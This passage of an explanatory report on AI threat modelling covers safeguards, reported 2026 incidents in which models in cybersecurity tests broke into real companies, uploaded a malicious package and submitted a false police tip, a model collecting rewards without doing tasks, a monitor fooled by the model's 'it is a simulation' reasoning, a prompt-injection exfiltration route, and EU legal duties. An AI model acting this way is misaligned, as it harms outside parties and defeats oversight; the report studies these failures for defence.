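*Limited permissions* give a system only the access its task requires. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so the limit applies whatever the model writes. If the assistant can open only the record of the patient named in the letter, a hidden instruction to fetch other records fails. This works only if the real permissions match the diagram and the enforcing software has no flaws.

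*Separation of trusted from untrusted input* keeps an outsider's text away from the part of the system that can act. The hospital could have a model with no tools read each letter and fill in a few fixed fields, such as date of birth and medical specialty. Another component would book the appointment from those fields without receiving the letter. This design depends on the fields being too narrow to carry instructions but wide enough to be useful. A weaker version labels the letter as untrusted and relies on the model to treat it that way.

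*Input and output filters* classify text before it reaches the model or leaves the system. They depend on harmful text looking different from legitimate text. In security work it often doesn't, because a request to test a network can read exactly like a request to attack one. Anthropic does not run its cyberattack filters during cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the intended activity.

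With *human approval*, a person must accept a proposed action before it takes effect. This works only if the person sees what will really happen, understands it and has time to refuse. A clerk who approves two hundred replies a day will probably approve a malicious one that resembles the rest, so approval suits rare and serious actions best. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that reduces how many actions the user must approve. A classifier judges each action that the user's rules have not already allowed, and the user has to decide only after the classifier refuses three times in a row.

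*Monitoring* means checking for harm while the system runs or afterwards. It depends on the records containing the evidence, the monitor interpreting them correctly, and the response coming before the damage is complete.

*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to collect rewards without doing the tasks properly, and resumed from an earlier copy. Rollback works only if a clean copy exists, defenders know when the trouble started, and the harm has stayed inside the system. The hospital can restore a cancelled appointment but cannot take back a record that a criminal has read. If detection is slow, a false note in the assistant's memory may already be in every backup.

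### Two filters with the same blind spot

Because each assumption can fail, organisations combine safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks.

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Independent here means that an attack that gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other attack to get past the second. If the second filter instead misses four fifths of what the first missed, 8% of attacks get through, because the first misses 10 out of 100 and the second misses 8 of those 10.

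In both cases the second filter misses 10% of all attacks. In the bad case, eight of its ten misses are attacks that the first filter also missed. Testing each filter separately would give the same results in both cases, so the hospital can tell whether both filters miss 1% or 8% of attacks only by running them on the same attacks.

Filters that use the same underlying model or learned from the same examples are likely to share blind spots, and an adaptive attacker will search for those blind spots. A mix of different kinds of safeguard will probably protect better. For example, a list of approved email addresses still applies when a phrase has fooled two language models.

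### Models that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August.

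All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside testing company that built the environment, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it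 had tried and failed to abandon its task. It tried to abandon the task eight times over the run, and an alert on the first attempt might have ended the exercise before any harm.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had depended mainly on one safeguard, the correct set-up of the test network, so when that failed, nothing else prevented the incidents. Detection was also slow. The fourth incident dated from January and the earliest of the other three from April. When Anthropic began its review on 23 July, it found suspicious records the same day and those three incidents the next. The evidence had been in its files for months, but its automated reviews had generally run after the tests and covered only a sample of the records. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

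PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, and Mythos 5 had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Removing the package stopped further infections but could not undo that intrusion.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the open connection sooner. The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence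 was unambiguous.

Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness in its models, but its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, but a result near 82% before release would have been hard to overlook.

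The tradeoff between safeguards and usability also played a part. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises that taught it to accept legitimate limits, but released a version trained without those exercises, which its staff found much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic also ran its existing safeguards over the records of the first three incidents. Its cyberattack filters would have stopped all three. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's.

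These are percentages of actions, not of attacks prevented. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a variation and was refused again. The internal model also tended to stop when blocked, but it was rarely blocked, perhaps because its attack looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier's instructions allowed exercises.

A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. The reasoning had repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated. This claim accompanied the harmful actions and also led the monitor to treat them as permitted. The model's restraint and the monitor therefore failed together,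 much like the filters that let 8% through.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor could let other attacks through. The same monitor probably caught the internal model's attack only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, since its actions alone gave little sign of it. Using one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't would catch more than either would alone.

All of this testing was static and used old records. An attacker who knew how the monitor worked could write its reasoning to avoid detection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming alongside tests on recorded incidents, which comes closer to testing against an adaptive attacker.

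### Tests with deliberate access to the internet

A model can go beyond a test exercise even when the network is configured as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice. With Anthropic's cyberattack safeguards off, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had assumed that the model would stay within the exercise, and had given it the means to do harm if it did not.

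Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) details one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

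Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

The failed assumption here was that practice on a live website has no effect outside the test. Anthropic could have foreseen the problem, because a program that fills in forms on random pages will eventually submit one that matters. Blocking submissions, or having a person approve them, would have been enough to prevent it. Spam handling on the police website spared the police a false lead, so the mild outcome is not evidence that Anthropic's defences worked.

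### Halting a job in 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster response, in which a central system tracks models' work across the company's research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) that a monitor stops a job by sending its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job sends a request to a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service recovers. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling Control Room, but a fault would also halt legitimate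 research.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the job if they could not. A job could therefore run for an hour after detection, which is longer than the PyPI package took to reach 15 systems. When the risk is high enough, monitors can now pause a job without waiting for a human decision.

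An hour would still have been a great improvement for Anthropic, whose test runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its own tests that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Neither method undoes what a model has already done, and halting a model's output does not stop a program it has already started on someone else's computer.

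Halting a run also depends on noticing the problem, and before August OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The flaw that led to the Hugging Face incident was unknown, but OpenAI could have listed the runs it was not monitoring. It has since used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI could then strengthen the boundaries that had failed.

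### What providers and deployers can each see

Control Room serves OpenAI's researchers. The company's public services have separate emergency arrangements, and a customer such as the hospital operates neither these nor Control Room. EU law gives providers and deployers different duties, but their defensive capability differs because they control and observe different parts of the system.

| | Provider | Deployer |
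|---|---|---|
| Can change | The model, its filters and who may hold an account | Permissions, tools, approved addresses and staff procedures |
| Can see | Attacks on many customers, and the model's internal activity | What happened after a reply left the model, and patients' complaints |
| Usually cannot see | Whether an action was authorised, and what harm followed | Attacks on other customers, and what the provider's filters miss |
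| Can undo | A faulty model update | Altered appointments and stolen passwords |

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven areas of harm. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. No hospital could learn about this range of operations from its own email. However, the provider can see that an email went to an outside address, but not whether the address belongs to a clinic or a criminal.

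Gaps in protection arise when one side relies on a fact that only the other can check. In the capture-the-flag incidents, Anthropic's instructions wrongly described a network that Irregular had built. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network's isolation before every test, have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

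The hospital can ask its provider which filters run on its account, what attacks the provider has tested them against, and who receives the alerts. Whatever the answers, it also needs its own way to stop the assistant. Its staff can cut off the assistant's access to the mailbox, and they can run a drill at night to measure how long that takes.

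## What the law adds to the assessment

Premise 3 is that law changes what an organisation must do about a risk, as well as adding to its cost. If a letter causes the hospital's assistant to leak patients' records overnight, EU data protection law usually requires the hospital to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, in addition to switching the assistant off. The deadline is the same whether the hospital expects a large fine or none.

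### Four roles of a legal duty

A legal duty can rule out an option, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a new example to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not release an AI system intended for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. Whether a provider may release such a generator therefore depends on what a red team can make it produce and what a blue team can prevent.

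A legal duty can determine whose harm an assessment counts. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A company assessing its own risks may otherwise think first of its lost revenue and reputation. In the hospital's threat statement, harm to the patients whose letters leak therefore comes before the hospital's own losses.

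Other duties require an organisation to run a test or keep a record, even if it is confident that its risk is small. A reporting duty sets a deadline once something goes wrong, so somebody has to be ready to recognise the event and collect the facts.

### Law as the price of a fine

The opposing view, that law matters only for the losses it may cause, is an old one. In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Treating a duty as an expected loss makes it comparable with other losses, which helps an organisation that cannot fix everything at once. It also accounts for how rarely some rules are enforced.

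Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion sells an assistant built on its own model. The maximum fine for most breaches of the Act is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so here it is €60 million. If the provider puts the chance of a fine at 1% a year and expects any fine to be a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost is €60,000 a year. On this reasoning, the provider should not buy a safeguard that costs €200,000 a year.

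A low estimate of the chance of enforcement would be defensible. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the European AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

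But for an assistant like this one, the AI Office can also order the provider to comply, take the system off the market, and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €274,000, for each day the provider disobeys. One day's delay could therefore cost more than a year of the safeguard. These powers exist to end the breach, and the provider cannot buy permission to continue. The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew this distinction in 1984 between a price, which people pay to do something permitted, and a sanction for doing something forbidden.

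The hospital example shows another weakness of measuring legal risk only by fines. Both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let each member state decide whether and how much to fine public bodies. In a country that does not fine public hospitals, the expected fine is zero, but the hospital still has to report the leak.

Measuring legal risk only by fines also rewards poor monitoring. A hospital that never notices its leaks is less likely to be fined for them, so its measured risk falls even though its patients are in more danger. And if a company records that it chose to break a rule because the fine was small, it has created evidence of intent, and intent is one of the factors the AI Act lists for setting the size of a fine.

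Adding lawsuits, withdrawal orders and lost customers to the cost estimate would improve it, but the hospital still would not know which facts the authority needs by the third day. The cost view works better for open-ended standards. Many duties require "appropriate" security or "acceptable" risk, and the GDPR lists the cost of implementation as a factor in choosing security measures. Premise 3 therefore holds firmly for bans, deadlines and compulsory steps. It is weaker for open standards, where the law specifies which harms an organisation must weigh but leaves much of the weighing to the organisation. Organisations can still reasonably use expected penalties to choose which legal gaps to close first.

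### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

Most of the AI Act's rules on threat modelling apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. Others are embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The rules were due to start applying to stand-alone systems in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

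A system already on the market by then is exempt from these duties until its provider significantly changes the design. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

The hospital's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only books appointments. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency is not a "safety component" of a product, unless its failure would endanger health. If the hospital has the assistant rank emergency patients by urgency, it moves onto the Annex III list. If its purpose makes it a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the later date applies. A threat model should record what the system is for, because a new use can bring new duties even if the software stays the same.

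### Risk management, security and the deployer's part

The European Commission publishes the amended Act article by article, and its pages on *Article 9*, *Article 15*, *Article 26* and *Article 73* contain most of what a threat-modelling team needs.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The Act's definition of risk, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), combines the probability of harm with its severity, much as NIST's does. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate those that could arise from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add what it learns once customers are using the system. It must then adopt safeguards until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act sets no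 figure for "acceptable", so the provider has to propose and defend one.

The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It cannot run its attacks, find that 4% succeed, and then set the limit at 5%. This partly addresses the problem Shostack raised about "good enough", because the provider has to define the term before anyone sees the results.

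A red-team finding can change the provider's legal position. Once testers have demonstrated a route to harm, the provider can no longer call it unforeseeable. A company that avoided testing for this reason would have limited legal protection, because Article 9 also covers risks that it could reasonably have foreseen.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It does not cover a shortage of night staff at the hospital, so the hospital needs its own threat model for risks like that.

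Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not listed, but a stranger's letter that redirects the assistant fits the general description. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks, so a filter that blocks some of them is unlikely to be enough.

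Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but it does not qualify its requirement of resilience against attackers. Taken literally, nobody could meet that second requirement, since many weaknesses in models have no known fix. The article then requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which is achievable but vague. Finck (2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules of Articles 15 and 55, to inform the standards and guidelines that could make them more precise.

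Article 26 gives deployers their own duties. A hospital with a high-risk system would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and monitor the system. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it had reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it would have to tell the provider and the authority and suspend use, so a blue team's ability to stop the assistant is part of complying with the law.

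Many deployers overlook these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, based on an adviser's work with such organisations, describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". The adviser asks whether a deployer can show evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system and how it escalates problems. An inventory of untested safeguards would not meet that standard. The article reports one practitioner's experience and gives no count of cases.

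### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The model inside the assistant is subject to different rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning highly capable models whose effects could spread widely through the EU market. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The hospital does not have to carry out the adversarial testing, and Article 55 does not entitle it to the results.

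The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A provider that signs its safety and security chapter commits to writing a framework for managing systemic risk and setting criteria for acceptable risk in advance. The provider then evaluates each model and releases it only if the risks meet the criteria. It must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider also commits to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as attempts to get around a model's refusals, and in most cases to evaluation by independent outsiders. It reports all this to the AI Office.

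The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that under the chapter, providers must also allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold them need staff, money, information and computing power. This allocation would help settle who has to act on a finding from a purple-team exercise.

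A provider that declines to sign the GPAI Code is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, codes have limited legal effect, and signing one creates no presumption of compliance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the code. The regulator can use a company's own account like this as a starting point for questions.

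The Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the Office's powers to obtain documents, gain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, with exceptions that include medical devices. National authorities supervise most other high-risk systems and deployers such as the hospital.

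Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access to documents and models is not enough. Providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The code's advance criteria partly do this, but each provider writes its own, so two companies can meet their criteria while accepting very different risks.

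### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows.

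artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, because the postponement does not mention it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027 or August 2028, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect until then. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers Article 73 and leaves out incidents with general-purpose models. Those already come under Article 55, which requires a report "without undue delay". The code turns this into limits of two to 15 days, including five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

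Most of these reporting periods start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so an organisation with poor detection reports later without missing the deadline. Anthropic, for example, took more than two months to discover the Philadelphia tip. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent such delays, but it has no deadline.

Article 73 can also conflict with a blue team's habits. After an attack, defenders want to patch the system and retry the attack. But the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A team that first saves an exact copy of the system, and knows whom to call, can contain the harm without destroying the evidence.

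### Duties outside the AI Act

The GDPR applies to the hospital's assistant now, whatever its class under the AI Act. The hospital is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the patients' data, and the assistant's provider is usually its "processor". Article 32 requires both to have security appropriate to the risk and a process for regularly testing whether it works. Article 35 requires the hospital to assess the impact on patients before any processing that is likely to be high-risk, which large-scale use of health records normally is. Article 33 requires it to report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The hospital must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a 96-hour limit that would cover only high-risk breaches, so the hospital should check the text in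 force when it writes its breach procedure.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, with exceptions that include medical devices. From 11 December 2027 they will have to assess cybersecurity risks, test their products regularly and ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The reporting rules started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to give an early warning of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or of a severe security incident, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, but it still has to meet that article's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

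California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers above the revenue threshold.

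NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, are both voluntary, even though the UK code uses the word "shall". The UK code includes threat modelling that covers attacks specific to AI, so it is closer to a red team's daily work than most of the binding texts. Either document can become binding through a contract. If the hospital writes the UK code into its purchase agreement, it can sue the provider for not following the code.

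| Text and status | Who bears the duty | Trigger | Evidence to keep | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (binding, not yet applicable) | Provider of a high-risk system | Release of the system | Risk file, thresholds set in advance, test results | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (embedded) |
| AI Act, Article 26 (binding, not yet applicable) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Use of the system | Logs, names of overseers, records of suspensions | Same start dates; logs for at least six months |
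| AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Release of the model; a serious incident | Record of adversarial tests, incident file | Incident reports without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 (binding, probably no effect yet) | Provider of a high-risk system | Awareness of a serious incident | Causal analysis, risk assessment, unaltered copy of the system | 15, 10 or 2 days |
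| General-purpose AI code (voluntary) | Providers that sign | Release of a model; a serious incident | Framework and model reports | 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| GDPR, Article 33 (binding) | Controller | Awareness of a breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Record of every breach, reported or not | 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (binding) | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Technical details, fixes, affected products | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
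| SB 53 (binding in California) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Account of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| NIST framework and UK code (voluntary) | Whoever adopts them | None in law | Whatever a contract specifies | None in law |

None of the binding texts in the table requires attackers, defenders and lawyers to work together, although EU rules make purple teaming compulsory for some financial firms. The texts require outcomes, tests and reports, which an organisation could try to produce by having separate teams work one after another.

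### Legal limits on testing

The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law still applies to both. EU countries must make it a crime to break into a computer system without permission. The hospital can permit a red team to attack its own mailbox and booking system, but not its provider's servers or a clinic that receives the assistant's replies. The test runs that reached real companies through an open connection show that a written scope also needs technical barriers.

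The red team also has to respect the people whose data it uses in testing. A test on real patient letters is itself a use of health data that the hospital has to justify, and a successful attack may start the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach. If the team fills the mailbox with letters about invented patients instead, a successful attack exposes nobody.

For some harms, the test output may be illegal. Depending on national law, a provider that tries to show its image generator cannot make child sexual abuse material may commit an offence if an attack succeeds. Before the red team starts, the provider's lawyers have to settle what the testers may attempt, and the testers may have to rely on indirect evidence.

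### Four hard cases

*A lawful system can have a high residual risk.* Suppose a private clinic buys a stand-alone emergency triage system in 2028, and a red team shows that a carefully worded message can move a patient to the front of the queue. If the provider first sold that model before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed it, Article 9 does not apply, however serious the finding, but the risk is the same as in a newer system. The clinic should therefore record legality and risk as separate judgements, and should not treat a lawyer's approval as a decision to go ahead. Other law may still apply. For example, if the clinic's GDPR assessment shows a high risk to patients that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the system.

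*A small harm may need a report.* Ranking findings only by size can therefore miss incidents that the law requires to be reported. For example, the hospital's assistant might send one patient's psychiatric referral to a stranger, who deletes it and says so. This would come near the bottom of a list of risks ranked by expected loss, but the hospital would probably still have to report it, because the information is sensitive and the hospital cannot verify the deletion. Even if it decided that no report was necessary, it would have to record the breach. Under SB 53, if a frontier model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, the deception can be a reportable incident even if nobody has come to harm, provided that it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

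*Two legal duties can conflict.* The blue team's plan to copy every letter and reply raises this problem. If the assistant were high-risk, Article 26 would require the hospital to keep logs for at least six months. The GDPR requires the hospital to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The AI Act gives priority to data protection law, but that does not settle what the hospital should log. The red and blue teams could test how much data detection requires by replaying planted attacks against a smaller log that contains only the time, the records opened, the tools called and the recipient's address. If the blue team catches as many attacks with this log as with the full copies, the hospital has little reason to keep the copies. If it catches far fewer, the hospital has evidence for keeping more, perhaps only for suspicious cases and with restricted access.

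*A deployer may need its provider's permission to test.* The hospital can attack its own permissions and procedures, but every malicious letter it sends to the assistant also reaches the provider's model, and the provider's terms may forbid that. The AI Act gives an ordinary deployer no general right to run such tests. A company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, and under the amended Article 25 the original provider must disclose known failure modes and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. To get access this way, the hospital would also have to take on all the duties of a provider.

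The GDPR is more useful here because it requires the hospital's contract with a processor to let the hospital, or an auditor it appoints, carry out audits and inspections. The GDPR does not make clear whether an audit includes a simulated attack, and a provider may offer a certificate instead. The hospital should therefore negotiate permission for simulated attacks before it signs. The permission should cover the accounts it may attack, the dates, the volume of traffic, who receives the findings and whether it may retest after a fix. If the provider refuses, the hospital has to treat the provider's safeguards as untested and limit what the assistant can access.

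## Putting attack, defence and legal duty into one risk assessment

Premise 4 is that judging attack, defence and law together leads to different decisions from judging them in turn. Testing it requires a way to combine results that have no common unit. A red team reports how many attacks succeed, a blue team reports what it notices and how fast it responds, and lawyers report bans, deadlines and minimum standards. Engineers have several methods for combining such results, most of which handle attack and defence better than law.

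### Likelihood-impact grids

With a likelihood-impact grid, assessors rate how likely a threat is and how much harm it would do, usually as low, moderate or high. They then look up the two ratings in a table to get a risk level. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies a grid with scores from 1 to 9 to an email agent much like the hospital's. In its scenario, a developer who runs a booking website lets OpenClaw read and answer customers' emails. A malicious customer emails a prompt injection to obtain other customers' records.

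The attacker has to both redirect the agent and get the data out. Assessors list the routes to each goal and rate how easy each route is, given the attacker's skill and the safeguards in the way. They take the rating of the easiest route to each goal, because an attacker would choose that route, and then use the lower of the two ratings, because the attacker needs to achieve both goals.

This scenario scores 9, the maximum. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send data out by email or hide it in the address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically. The score falls to 3 only when the developer restricts outgoing email to approved addresses and cleans image links. A blue team that didn't know about the image route might have stopped at the sandbox, so combining attack and defence has some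 benefit.

Van hamme and colleagues consider the law only once in their assessment, when they rate the impact as high because disclosing personal data has regulatory implications. Once the score is down to 3, or "moderate", a manager could accept the risk without learning that every remaining leak may have to be reported to the authorities.

The scores also rank risks without measuring how far apart they are, so arithmetic on them is not valid. A 9 ranks above a 3, but it does not mean three times the risk. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first rates as medium and the second as high, although the first loses more fuel, at 52.5 pounds a week. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical grids can correctly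 and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Krisper would abandon grids altogether, while Cox advises using them cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. A grid is a quick way to pick out the few threats in a long list that deserve a closer look, but a poor way to choose between safeguards. If a bank counts anything that happens more than once a year as highly likely, a safeguard that cuts leaks from 20 a year to 2 doesn't change the score.

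### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree shows the steps an attacker needs and the safeguards that oppose them. The attacker's goal is at the top, and branches lead down to smaller steps. Assessors estimate a probability for each of the lowest steps and combine them upwards:

- If the attacker needs both of two steps, the probability is *p*₁ × *p*₂.
- If either step is enough, it is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).
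- If a safeguard that works with probability *q* opposes a step, it is *p* × (1 − *q*).

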